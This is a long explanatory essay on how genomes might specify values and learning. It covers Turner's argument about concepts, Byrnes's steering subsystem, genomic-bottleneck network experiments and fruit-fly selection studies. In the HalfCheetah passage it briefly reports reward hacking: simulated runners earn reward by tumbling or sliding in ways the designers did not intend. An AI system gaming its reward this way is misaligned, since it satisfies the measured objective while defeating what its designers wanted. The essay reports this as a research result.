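He began with an engineering problem. Suppose programmers want an AI system to value trees. The system will probably form an internal representation of trees during training, but nobody can predict where in the network it will be or what form it will take. The programmers therefore cannot write code in advance that will find the representation and reward the system for thinking about trees.

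Turner argued that the genome has the same problem with human concepts. People's knowledge of the world is probably mostly in the cortex, and he assumed that the cortex starts out with more or less random connections. Even the general area that processes language varies from person to person, so the location of any one concept, such as death, must be at least as unpredictable. Without a predictable location, the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and triggers fear. Nor can it specify circuits that detect thoughts about one's family, seeking power, or being cheated.

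The senses differ because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. A genome could therefore specify a circuit that takes these signals and produces a feeling of reward in response to anything resembling a cute face. Animals appear to have inborn machinery of roughly this type. Zador reports that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them. Each individual still has to learn which face belongs to whom.

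Turner concluded that the genome specifies only relatively simple things: reward circuits attached to the senses, the general layout of the brain's learning systems, and settings for how each region learns. More abstract values would develop from experience. For example, people might come to fear death because they realize it would end almost everything else they care about.

Turner considered whether brains might avoid the problem by all arranging their concepts in a similar pattern, so that the concept of a person always forms at about the same position relative to the areas that detect edges and shapes. A genome could then specify a circuit that reads from that position. He objected that people born blind have very differently organized brains, so the circuit would read from the wrong place, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. One reader doubted that this settled the question,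 because nobody knows how differences in the brain's physical layout relate to the computation it performs.

Turner estimated a less than 4% chance that the genome can directly access several interesting mental events. He raised this to 8% after talking to Ngo and later cut it to 3%, partly because of an old dispute about newly hatched chicks. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behavior, had attributed their pecking to an inborn tendency. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman answered with research by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman complained that calling a behavior innate does nothing to explain how it develops.

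The chicks are weaker evidence for Turner than he suggests. Almost every chick develops inside an egg and makes these movements, so almost every chick pecks. A genome that relies on these movements still produces pecking, and it may need fewer instructions than one that specifies pecking directly.

### Imprinting, bodily signals and burrows

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, replied that evolution must have solved Turner's problem many times, because learned circuits would otherwise have been of little use to animals that already had inborn ones. He called the solution proxy matching, in which the genome specifies a crude detector that happens to respond to the same things as a concept the brain is about to learn. The detector guides learning during a critical period, and then the learned concept takes over.

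Cannell's clearest example is imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to its parents. The inborn detector is crude and responds to something like "a large moving thing that stays nearby". This is nearly always a parent, so the chick learns what its parent looks like and then follows only that animal. If a human or a glider is there instead during the critical period, the chick may become attached to that. It would not make this mistake if it were born with a complete description of its parent.

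Turner replied that imprinting relies on features the chick can see, and he had already agreed that the genome can use the senses. He asked what proxy could reliably identify an abstract idea such as "this person is cheating me". Cannell made the plausible but untested suggestion that proxies can work in stages. In jealousy, inborn circuits would first help to establish whom a person desires. Other circuits would respond to signs of attraction, such as smiles, laughter and gaze direction, and together the circuits would identify when the desired person is attracted to someone else.

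Another critic thought that a genome could identify a concept by examples. If it somehow encoded a few compressed images of trees, the brain could later find whichever neuron responded to them most strongly. The genome might similarly identify death as whatever follows severe pain and illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner replied that several of these clues are themselves abstract concepts that the genome would have trouble locating. A colleague added that children often have to be told that death is not just a long sleep.

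A different reply is that animals found food, avoided danger and reproduced long before any of them had a cortex, so they already had chemical and nervous systems for regulating hunger, fear and sex. When the cortex evolved, the genome only had to connect it to the existing signals from the body, not find the concept of food in it. A brain that learns to predict its own hunger will form concepts of the things that relieve it, and those concepts will be linked to hunger from the start. Turner agreed that this sounded right and that he should have discussed it, but he doubted that it shows the genome can reach abstract ideas.

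Complex innate behavior is compatible with Turner's claim about learned concepts, though it is also often raised as an objection. Burrowing deer mice, for example, clearly inherit more than a general ability to learn, and they show that genomes can encode elaborate behavior, which Turner did not deny. But a mouse may not need a concept of a burrow to dig one. Touch, posture and inborn patterns of movement might be enough, and the genome can access all of these.

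Behavior that looks like a complicated inherited plan may also come from a simple inherited preference. One commenter mentioned that captive beavers chew wood to no purpose, and took this to suggest that beavers inherit an enjoyment of chewing and acquire the wish for a shelter, rather than inheriting instructions for using wood in a dam.

The number of genes found to control a behavior can be misleading. In some strains of honey bee, workers open the cells of larvae that have died of disease and remove the bodies, which protects the colony. After crossing bees from different strains in the 1960s, Walter Rothenbuhler proposed that one gene controls whether workers open the cells and another whether they remove the larvae. Two genes may be enough to turn the behavior on or off, but they cannot encode all of it, because a worker also needs circuits for smelling dead larvae, gripping wax and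 carrying loads, and those depend on many other genes that all honey bees share.

### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposes dividing the brain into two subsystems to explain how crude inborn signals could direct sophisticated thoughts. The "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. According to Byrnes, it acquires all its useful knowledge during life. The "steering subsystem" consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the genome specifies its circuits in detail. It controls basic reactions such as flinching and produces the rewards that guide learning.

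Suppose a hungry person thinks of walking to a bakery. The steering subsystem has no concept of a bakery, but the learning subsystem has often predicted the taste of food correctly and now predicts it again. The steering subsystem responds with a reward, which encourages the person to keep thinking about the plan and then to carry it out. The genome only has to specify what to do with a signal that means "food is coming", and experience determines which thoughts produce that signal.

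This is different from the idea that parents and society can shape a person at will with rewards and punishments. A comment on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* calls that idea preposterous and argues that the reward function is inside the person's head. Outside events are only some of its inputs, so parents can partly influence what a child finds rewarding but cannot decide it.

Byrnes's proposal also suggests why brains that plan would evolve. If the steering subsystem rewards promising thoughts as well as pleasant events, the brain can compare imagined actions before it tries any of them. The same short list of inborn rewards then applies to plans that no ancestor considered. A learner that could only repeat what had worked before would get less use out of that list.

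If Byrnes is right, the steering subsystem should contain many types of specialized cells despite its small size, because each inborn reaction needs its own circuit. The learning subsystem could manage with fewer types but many more cells. A cell atlas of the whole mouse brain, published in 2023 by the Allen Institute for Brain Science and its collaborators, is broadly consistent with this. It groups about four million cells into more than 5,300 clusters by which genes are active in them. The lower part of the brain, including the hypothalamus and much of the brainstem, has many types of neuron that differ only slightly. The upper part, including the cortex, has fewer, more distinct types.

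However, the variety of cell types is only a rough guide to inherited information. Two similar types in the hypothalamus might have different connections or do almost the same job. The atlas does not record what each type does for the animal. It also cannot show that the cortex begins life without useful knowledge, because a cortex with few cell types could still have inborn patterns of connection. The infant monkeys' preference for faces fits either view, since the circuit responsible might be in the brainstem or in the cortex.

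### When inheriting more would not help

None of these obstacles would matter if animals had nothing to gain from inheriting more. Ngo considered this unlikely but did not rule it out. Newborn deer can walk, so evolution presumably could have given human newborns the same ability. Perhaps it didn't because human babies, whom adults carry and feed, have little use for walking. Ngo added that deer probably acquired the ability over a very long time, whereas he was more interested in rapid change.

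Some knowledge would be harmful to inherit because it goes out of date, and some is so easy to learn that inheriting it would save almost nothing. Teaching and imitation also make inheritance less valuable, since a child who can copy an adult toolmaker gets most of the benefit of an inborn skill, along with any recent improvements. One commenter observed that there would be less need for general intelligence if minds could transfer knowledge directly or if genes could program behavior directly. The commenter also suggested, without evidence, that humans may be specialists in imitation who were less clever than Neanderthals.

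An inborn skill that takes 10,000 letters of DNA needs an advantage of only about 0.012% to survive mutation. Many human skills must give a far larger advantage when inborn, because people otherwise spend years learning them. If the genome still lacks such skills, limited storage is an unlikely reason. More likely, the right mutations never occurred together, the skill depends on concepts that the genome cannot reach, or conditions changed too quickly.

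### Pressure for brevity and pressure for learning

Maintenance is the only one of these limits that directly penalizes long descriptions. The penalty is probably weak for behaviors that matter a lot to survival and stronger for fine detail. It could be much stronger if the human genome already has nearly as many functional letters as selection can preserve, but the models of sexual populations allow far more.

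Experience cannot be written into DNA, and this favors learning however long the genome is. An animal with an infinite genome would still have to find out where this year's food is. The slowness of selection favors behaviors that a few mutations can produce, because those evolve sooner. But those mutations can be the last additions to a very long description already in the genome, as in the honey bees.

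Indirect control affects which descriptions are short. "Fear death" takes two words in English but might take an enormous amount of DNA, because the genome would have to specify how to find the concept in a brain that has not yet formed it. A reward for sweetness and an aversion to pain, plus the capacity to learn what leads to each, may need much less DNA. This favors learners, and also planners if Byrnes is right about imagined rewards.

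Hubinger and colleagues based their information funnel on this same indirectness. But an indirect code can be any length if extra letters are no burden, so indirectness leads to compression only if something makes shorter codes more likely to evolve. The burden of maintaining extra letters could do this if it is large enough. Wentworth suggested another possibility, that searches such as evolution and gradient descent tend to find compressed solutions by default, which would apply even without a genome.

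## Networks grown from a small artificial genome

It is uncertain how strongly natural selection penalizes a long genome. In an artificial network, an experimenter can strictly limit the size of the genome and see how much it can still encode. Shuvaev and colleagues did this by training small networks to generate the weights of larger ones. Their results are mainly relevant to the third premise, that a learner or planner that behaves well can be described more briefly than an innate repertoire of good behavior.

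### How a g-network builds a p-network

The p-network (p for phenotype, the organism that a genome produces) performs a task, such as recognizing handwritten digits. The g-network (g for genome) is much smaller. Given the labels of any two neurons in the p-network, it outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running the g-network on every pair of connected neurons produces all of the p-network's weights.

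Each label is a string of binary digits, which Shuvaev and colleagues compare to the molecular markers on a real neuron. In the handwriting task each label had ten digits, so the g-network had 20 inputs. An input neuron's label gave its pixel's position in the image, with five digits for each coordinate. These labels used a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit. In ordinary binary, 3 is 00011 and 4 is 00100, which differ in three digits, but in a Gray code they are 00010 and 00110. Neighboring pixels therefore had similar labels, which made it easy for the g-network to give them similar weights. Neurons in the middle layer have no natural order, so their labels were ordinary binary numbers from 1 to 800.

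Training went through the following cycle:

1. The program gave the p-network random weights and trained it on 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set.
2. It then trained the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new weights. Each training example consisted of the labels of two neurons and the weight between them.
3. The g-network generated a complete new set of weights, which replaced the trained ones.
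4. The p-network resumed training from these generated weights, and the cycle repeated 500 times.

At the end, the g-network generated one more p-network, which had to classify images it had never met, with no training of its own.

The g-network is too small to reproduce every weight exactly, so each new p-network it generates loses some detail. The next round of training starts from weights that a small genome can encode. Over many rounds, this should produce a p-network that is good at its task and easy to compress. In a 2021 preprint, Shuvaev and colleagues explain that they could also have adjusted the g-network directly from the p-network's errors on the images, but found this inefficient because it required regenerating all the weights for every small batch of images.

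Deeper networks needed an extra step because an untrained g-network produced weights too poor for a nine-layer p-network to learn from. In the early rounds, the program kept most of the p-network's trained weights and mixed in a small proportion of the generated ones. It raised this proportion quickly, and for most of the 500 rounds the generated weights almost completely replaced the trained ones.

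### What the training rewarded

Shuvaev and colleagues express their goal as minimizing

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where G is the genome, E₀(G) is the p-network's error before any training, and H(G) is the amount of information in the genome. The number γ sets how much a longer genome counts against it. They used the number of parameters in the g-network, meaning the numbers that training can adjust, as a stand-in for H(G).

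In practice, the researchers chose the size of the genome in advance and minimized the error for that size, so a genome gained nothing by being shorter than the limit.

E₀ measures performance only at birth, so two genomes that produce equally incompetent newborns would get the same score, even if one newborn were much better at learning.

### Why the genome can stay small

The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons, but the g-network can grow much more slowly. Giving each of N neurons a different label takes log₂N binary digits, so doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. If the g-network's inner layers stay the same size, its number of parameters grows linearly with log N.

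Ten binary digits can label about 1,000 neurons, and 34 can label the ten billion neurons of the human cortex. In a g-network whose first inner layer has 30 neurons, adding one digit to the label of each of the two neurons in a connection adds 60 weights. Going from ten digits to 34 therefore adds only 1,440 weights, while the number of possible connections rises from about a million to 10²⁰.

Other ways to compress a network don't scale like this. Engineers can often delete 90% of a network's connections with little loss of accuracy, but a genome would still have to list the remaining connections. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that this list would take about 260 terabytes for the cortex. An older technique, HyperNetworks, stores several numbers for each neuron, so its code grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons.

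Logarithmic growth is only a minimum, because a g-network of this size can assign a weight to every connection but cannot produce every pattern of weights. The patterns that make a brain work may require larger inner layers. The calculation also leaves out the information needed to label the neurons. The program supplied the labels, including the position of each pixel, without using any of the genome's parameters, but an embryo must somehow give its neurons their markers.

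Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used a different compact code and found that labels for neurons can take very many parameters or very few. In their model, each neuron has a level of activity for each of several "genes", and a small table gives the effect of every pair of genes on the connection between two neurons. They used it to generate a simple digit classifier with no middle layer. When the genome stored each neuron's gene levels separately, it needed about half as many parameters as the classifier to get more than 80% of digits right. They then made each gene's activity fall off smoothly with distance from a central point, as happens with many genes in real tissue, and the genome needed less than 2% as many parameters as the classifier.

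### Skill before training

Shuvaev and colleagues tested image recognition on two standard datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 color images in ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. Random guessing is correct 10% of the time on either. The MNIST p-network had 636,010 parameters and the CIFAR-10 p-network had 1,369,738.

| Task | Parameters in genome | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained |
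|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,378 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The paper describes 94% accuracy on MNIST as almost equal to the fully trained result, although it means three times as many errors. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 24% even with the largest genome, compared with 11% after full training. But these networks had never been trained, and one grown from a genome of only 613 numbers recognized nearly four in five digits.

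The CIFAR-10 network inherited a convolutional design that its genome did not have to encode. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The experimenters chose this design and kept it fixed, so the count of 14,958 parameters does not include it.

The next experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of labeled examples. In the video game BeamRider, the player shoots down enemy ships. The p-network had 3.3 million parameters and chose one of nine actions in response to the picture on the screen. With 492-fold compression, a network grown from the genome played its first game almost as well as the fully trained network. Performance fell little up to about 3,500-fold compression, where the genome had fewer than 1,000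 parameters. However, several hundred games of training only doubled the original network's score, so the game is a weak test of how much ability compression preserves. Results for another game, Space Invaders, were similar.

The most interesting result came from HalfCheetah, a simulated running body. The network receives the positions, angles and speeds of the body's joints and sets the force applied at each one. It is rewarded mainly for moving forward quickly. With ordinary networks that had random weights, the body flailed at first. After thousands of attempts it moved fast, but often by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. Engineers call this reward hacking, because the network earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. With networks generated from a genome, the body ran conventionally from the first attempt.

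Shuvaev and colleagues then raised gravity by 50%. Both kinds of network did badly at first. Those generated from a genome recovered within several hundred attempts, but the ordinary ones took much longer, probably because tumbling and sliding worked only under the original gravity and the ordinary networks had to unlearn them first.

This supports Zador's idea that a small genome acts as a regularizer, but the evidence is limited. The p-network had only 6,092 parameters and was compressed only 4.9-fold, far less than in the other tasks. The learning curves came from four training runs. The compressed networks also went through repeated cycles of training and rebuilding, which might discourage odd gaits regardless of genome size. Running the same cycles with a genome as large as the p-network would distinguish between the two explanations.

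### Transfer to new tasks

A compressed genome might also help with tasks that earlier generations were never trained on. Shuvaev and colleagues first tested this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as the handwritten digits. A p-network generated from the MNIST genome learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. They thought the genome had encoded features specific to digits because both tasks were too simple to require general knowledge of images.

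A second test transferred weights from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a collection of house number photographs. A network starting from random weights needed about 20 passes through the SVHN training images, while one starting from the uncompressed weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10 needed only one. Weights generated by a CIFAR-10 genome worked just as well, even though the genome held 92 times fewer numbers than the uncompressed weights.

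Compression helped when the experimenters transferred only the lower layers, which process an image first and detect simple features. They gave the remaining layers random weights. With a first layer generated from the genome, the network reached 50% correct after about 3.2 passes through the images, compared with 4.8 passes when the first layer came directly from the trained network. The network also learned faster when the first two layers both came from the genome. Transferring only the last two layers made the network learn more slowly than it would have from random weights.

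The results for the lower layers are the best evidence in these experiments that compression can help an animal learn. A genome that encoded general features and left the rest to be learned would help an animal learn more than one that also encoded the last layers. In real visual systems, too, the early stages are much alike across species and the later stages are more specialized. But the experimenters chose which layers to transfer. The CIFAR-10 genome encoded all nine, including the last layers, which hindered learning.

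### What the results mean for learners

Shuvaev and colleagues found that an innate repertoire can be described far more briefly than by a list of weights, but they did not measure the description length of an equally good learner. If fewer than 1,000 numbers can encode skilled play of a video game, a shortage of DNA is a weaker reason to leave such skills to learning.

The experiments could not have shown a preference for learners because every network used the same learning rule. That rule, gradient descent, was part of the program; it was not encoded in the genome and took up none of its parameters. The tasks also stayed the same across generations, so a network that inherited the right weights had nothing left to learn. Nor could the networks plan, because each p-network converted its input directly into an answer or an action.

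A better test of the premise would let a genome of limited size encode a learning rule as well as starting weights, and score each network over its whole life. The genome's parameters could then go to whichever was more valuable. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest optimizing learning rules jointly with wiring as a possible extension.

On CIFAR-10, a compressed network started at a higher level than a network with random weights, but its learning curve was otherwise the same from that point on. Compression preserved the skill but did not make the network learn the original task faster, which surprised Shuvaev and colleagues.

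One control experiment on MNIST gave a different result. The experimenters shuffled the weights that the g-network had generated among the network's connections. Accuracy fell to chance, as expected, but the network then learned markedly faster. The shuffled weights no longer contained any knowledge of digits, only a suitable mixture of large and small values. A few numbers are enough to describe such a mixture, so a very short description improved learning without providing any innate skill. Engineers already choose the spread of a network's starting weights with care, so this is a small effect to build on, but it is closer to the third premise than the main results are.

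Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's news article about the work suggests that people may be able to "act intelligently and learn quickly" because the genome's limits force them to adapt. The experiments do not show that compression speeds up learning in general, and the CIFAR-10 result suggests that it does not always do so. According to the article, the untrained networks are almost as effective as state-of-the-art AI at tasks like image recognition. The paper, however, compares them with ordinary trained versions of the same networks, and states that its authors did not try to compete with the best systems.

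Zador usually emphasizes innate ability instead, and his lecture slides contain the statement "Animal learning is no better than machine learning".

### Gradients and inherited experience

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not a realistic model of evolution. Gradient descent trains both the p-network and the g-network, so every parameter in the genome receives a signal about which way to change, whereas mutations are unguided. The genome is also trained on the learned weights of the previous p-network, which amounts to Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of traits that a parent acquired during its life.

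This second difference is important to the argument about learners because the algorithm removes the barrier between experience and DNA that gives real animals a reason to learn. Innate skill is then much easier to acquire than it would be in nature. The experiments therefore show that short genomes for these skills exist, but not that natural selection would produce them.

Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the overall effect still resembles Darwinian evolution. They cite the Baldwin effect, in which a behavior that animals first have to learn gradually becomes inborn because selection favors those that learn it fastest. This process doesn't require Lamarckian inheritance, but it depends on suitable mutations and may take many generations.

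Other researchers use evolutionary search to find the compact code. In HyperNEAT, the genome is a small network that takes the positions of two neurons and outputs the connection between them. An evolutionary algorithm changes this small network and keeps the versions that perform well. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) adds the animal's age as an input, so that one genome can generate a controller's connections at every stage of growth. The aim is to keep performance high as the network changes. This is closer to what a real genome has to do, since a growing animal must function throughout its development.

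Alexei Koulakov, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that a real genome would have to compress the cortex about 400,000-fold. The largest compression with little loss in the experiments was about 3,500-fold. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because larger networks may contain more repetition and so compress further. But a network that plays one game is also a poor guide to an animal that has to feed, flee, mate and navigate. These results don't show whether a genome for ten skills would need ten times as many parameters or only slightly more.

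### Compact genomes that have to learn

Barabási and colleagues also optimized genomes to produce networks that learn quickly. They used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network received one example of each of five unfamiliar characters, adjusted its weights in two steps, and then had to classify new examples. An outer loop changed the genome's wiring rules to improve the network's performance after those two steps.

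An uncompressed network reached 89.5% accuracy. A network grown from a genome with a tenth as many parameters did slightly better, at 90.5%, and one grown from a genome compressed 25-fold did about as well, at 89.3%. Stronger compression, which also required the smooth spatial pattern of gene activity, reduced accuracy to 86.1% at 500-fold and 83.2% at 1,000-fold. The uncompressed network peaked sooner but, unlike the compressed ones, then got worse with further training because it overfitted its training characters.

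A somewhat smaller genome made the network a slightly better learner, while a much smaller one made it worse. This fits the idea that compression acts as a regularizer better than the idea that the tightest genomes produce the best learners. The experiment includes no direct comparison with an innate repertoire, because the test characters were new and no inherited list of answers could have covered them. The network again learned by gradient descent, although the outer loop adjusted its step size.

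Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, make the stronger claim that evolution can give networks a starting structure that speeds up learning. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, judged the evidence useful but incomplete and thought it unclear how much the models differed from earlier ones.

### A genome for repeated modules

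In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, published in June 2026, Mani Hamidi and three co-authors used a g-network to connect copies of a single module. Their design comes from reservoir computing, in which a network's internal connections stay fixed and training adjusts only the output connections. The internal neurons feed signals back to one another, so the network can retain a trace of earlier inputs.

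Two tasks tested the networks' short-term memory. In both, the network receives ones and zeros one at a time. In the parity task, it must report whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of ones. In the matching task, it must report whether the latest digit is the same as the one n steps earlier. A single network must give the answer for every n up to a maximum N, so the tasks become harder as N increases.

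Training began with one module of 20 to 80 neurons and N = 2. Once the module was more than 98% accurate, the program attached a copy of it and raised N to 3. It added another copy each time the network mastered the next level. All copies had the same internal connections, but the connections from one module to the next could differ. Hamidi and colleagues compared two ways to set the connections between modules. Gradient descent either adjusted each connection directly or adjusted a small g-network that generated them all. The g-network's inputs were the two neurons to be connected and the module number.

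The g-network could handle tasks just as difficult as a directly trained network could, with far fewer trained parameters. With 80 neurons per module, each module has 6,400 connections to the next, and direct training has to set every one. The g-network needs only ten more numbers for each additional module. The advantage was smaller with small modules, which have fewer connections.

Hamidi and colleagues also tested robustness by adding random changes to the connections of networks that had mastered every level up to N = 40. When modules had fewer than 60 neurons, networks wired by a g-network kept more of their accuracy than directly trained ones. Larger modules were robust under either method, presumably because they had more redundancy.

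The connections into different modules were nearly uncorrelated in the directly trained networks, with average correlations between 0.05 and 0.14, but strongly correlated in the generated networks, with averages between 0.67 and 0.90. Some of this similarity is built into the method, because one small g-network generates all the connections and the module's number is only one of its inputs. But the generated networks still solved the tasks, so the extra variety in the directly trained wiring was unnecessary.

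These results strengthen the case that regular wiring can account for much of the gap between genome and brain. They are weaker evidence about learning, because Hamidi and colleagues define learning efficiency as the highest N a network has mastered divided by the number of parameters in training. A network with fewer parameters therefore scores higher even if it needs just as much experience. Some g-networks were slow to start, depending on their random initial values, while direct training was much less sensitive to initial values.

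The experimenters also decided in advance which connections the genome would generate and which the network would learn. They suggest that an evolutionary search could vary this layout. Such a search could test the third premise more directly if it also let the genome determine how much of the network is learned.

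## Fruit flies, simulated populations and the value of learning

Many biologists explain the evolution of learning without referring to genome size. They argue that selection favors learning when conditions vary between generations, or within one lifetime, and an animal can detect which conditions it is in. If they are right, learning could have spread even in animals with unlimited DNA. The fourth premise, that evolution produced learners because learning saved DNA, would then need separate evidence.

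### Early mistakes and long lives

A learner starts at a disadvantage because it makes mistakes while it is learning. Shuvaev and colleagues used a simple model of survival to illustrate this:

p(t + 1) = p(t)[1 − a(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the chance that an animal is still alive at time t, and c(t) is the proportion of its actions that are correct. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how dangerous mistakes are. If a is 0.1 and an animal is right 90% of the time, it has a 1% chance of dying at each step.

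In Zador's example, one species starts at 98% of its adult ability and the other at 50%. If these percentages are proportions of correct actions, the second species catches up steadily over 30 days, and a is 0.1, then about 94% of the first species and 44% of the second are alive at the end of that period. The two species die at the same rate from then on, so the second never makes up its losses.

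Shuvaev and colleagues applied the model to their digit-recognizing networks, assuming that survival depended on recognizing digits. Within several dozen generations, networks grown from a genome completely replaced those that started with random weights. The researchers acknowledged that real life is more complicated and that the model doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

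The outcome can be different if the learner eventually becomes more skilled. Suppose one animal is 90% correct from birth, while a learner rises steadily from 10% to 98% over 30 steps and then stays there. With one action per step, the learner makes about 14 mistakes in the first 30 steps and the other animal makes three. After that, the learner makes 0.08 fewer mistakes per step, so it needs another 140 steps to make up the difference. From about step 171, the learner is more likely to be alive than the other animal.

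The step at which the learner overtakes hardly depends on how dangerous mistakes are. If a is 0.01, the learner overtakes at step 171, and if a is 0.1, at step 176. But about 84% of animals live that long in the safer case, compared with 17% in the more dangerous one. Learning takes even longer to become an advantage in animals that reproduce throughout their lives, because fewer learners are alive to reproduce during the early steps. If mistakes are rarely fatal, the learner's total number of offspring catches up at around step 330.

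In this calculation, long-lived animals have the same reason to learn regardless of why inborn skill stops at 90%. The genome may be too small to encode the rest, or the rest may depend on facts that vary by place or year, so that no inherited answer is always right. One way to test the second explanation is to change the environment while keeping genome size the same, as researchers have done with fruit flies.

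### Flies that remember a bitter taste

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for 51 generations in conditions where a good memory increased the number of offspring. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes the procedure. In each generation, 150 adults from each of eight populations could lay eggs on two jellies, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one jelly also contained quinine, which is bitter. The flies laid less than 2% of their eggs on that jelly.

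The researchers then provided fresh jellies without quinine for another six hours. They raised the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had never contained quinine. The bitter fruit was pineapple in one generation and orange in the next. Eight control populations followed the same schedule but never encountered quinine.

Because the fruits alternated, an inborn preference was worse than having no preference. Flies that always laid 90% of their eggs on orange would put 90% in the right place in one generation and 10% in the next. Success multiplies across generations, so the right average is the geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. Flies with no preference would average 50%, and flies that remembered the quinine could do better.

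At first, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From generation 15, the selected flies consistently laid more eggs on the correct fruit than the control flies did. Mery estimated that by generation 23 their better learning would give them a 15% reproductive advantage under these conditions.

The selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. They changed their preference after a single 45-minute exposure to a jelly with quinine, whereas control flies needed three or five exposures, depending on the fruit. After seven exposures the two groups performed equally well. In a separate test, the selected flies still avoided the bitter fruit three hours after five exposures, but the control flies showed no effect after two hours.

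The improvement extended beyond orange and pineapple. The selected flies also learned to avoid apple or tomato, which their ancestors had not met in the experiment, while the control flies did not. The selected flies were no better at detecting diluted fruit juice, and their preferences without quinine had not changed, so they had inherited a better ability to learn rather than new tastes.

The selected and control flies came from the same wild stock, so there is no reason to think their genomes differed much in size. A change in the environment was enough to improve learning. However, the flies' ancestors could already learn, so the experiment does not explain how learning first evolved or why mammals learn so much more than flies.

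### The costs of learning

Mery and Kawecki selected for learning only indirectly. A fly could also contribute more to the next generation by laying more eggs on both fruits, and any harm that came with better learning counted against the fly. Selection could therefore act on both the harms and the benefits of learning.

According to Mery, later tests showed that larvae from the selected populations competed less successfully than larvae from the control populations. The selected flies had this disadvantage whether or not they ever learned anything. Using the ability brought a further disadvantage, because flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies in similar conditions with nothing to learn.

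Learning ability also seems to trade off against lifespan. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning Ability and Longevity* that flies bred for better learning had shorter lives. Young flies from other populations, bred for long life, did almost 40% worse on a standard test of learning about smells, although the difference disappeared with age.

Kawecki suggests in *Evolutionary ecology of learning* that trade-offs like these may be one reason fruit flies have not evolved to learn as well as they could. Wild flies already carried the genetic variation for better learning, since selection needed only about 15 generations to bring it out. Learning in nature is therefore more likely to be limited by its effects on growth, fertility and lifespan than by a lack of DNA. Any DNA an animal saves by learning has to be weighed against these effects.

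### When experience is a good guide

A variable environment favors learning only if experience is informative. Suppose orange is the better fruit in a fraction f of generations, where f is at least one half. A fly with a complete inborn preference for orange is right with probability f. A fly that follows its own experience is right with probability r, the probability that experience identifies the better fruit. Learning leads to better choices when r is greater than f, but evolution favors it only if the difference is large enough to outweigh the disadvantages of learning.

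In Mery and Kawecki's first experiment, f was one half and the quinine was always a correct guide, so conditions were ideal for learning. If orange were better in 90% of generations and experience were a correct guide only 75% of the time, an inborn preference would do better than learning. If the best fruit changed at random and experience were a correct guide only half the time, learning would be useless despite the variation.

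Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested this idea in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). They bred populations of fruit flies for 30 generations, varying how reliable experience was and how predictable the best choice was. Some patterns of change favored learning and others selected against it, as their mathematical model had predicted.

In further work, Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with either a color or a smell over dozens of generations. According to the review *Origins of Knowledge*, the results supported the idea that what a species learns depends on which associations were reliable for its ancestors.

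In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) found that learning can evolve even when the same choice is always best, although the comparison of r and f suggests that it should not. For 47 generations, they bred some fly populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. In half of these populations, the wrong fruit contained quinine, so the flies could learn to avoid it. By generation 46, flies from these populations learned better than flies from the populations bred without quinine.

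The likely explanation is that the flies' inborn preferences were still weak. The simple comparison assumes that a fly with the right instinct always follows it, but after almost 50 generations no population had come close to laying all its eggs on the right fruit without quinine, so learning could still improve the result. Learning might lose its advantage once the inborn preference was complete, or keep it permanently if flies cannot evolve a complete one. Here learning made up for slow or incomplete inherited change, which required neither a variable environment nor a full genome.

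### From learned behavior to instinct

In the Baldwin effect, a learned behavior gradually becomes inborn. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Their 1,000 simulated individuals each had 20 genes, and each gene controlled one connection in a small network. A gene could set its connection correctly, set it wrongly, or leave it open. Each individual had up to 1,000 attempts to guess its open settings at random, stopping when all 20 connections were correct. The sooner it succeeded, the more likely it was to reproduce. An individual with 19 correct settings and one wrong one did no better than an individual with none correct.

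If every gene fixed its connection at random, only about one individual in a million would have the right combination. Selection could not favor any individual over another until that one appeared, and mating would then probably break up its combination. With learning, an individual that has 15 correct settings and five open ones needs about 32 guesses on average, while one with ten open settings needs about 1,000. Selection can therefore favor individuals that are closer to the solution, even if they have not inherited all of it.

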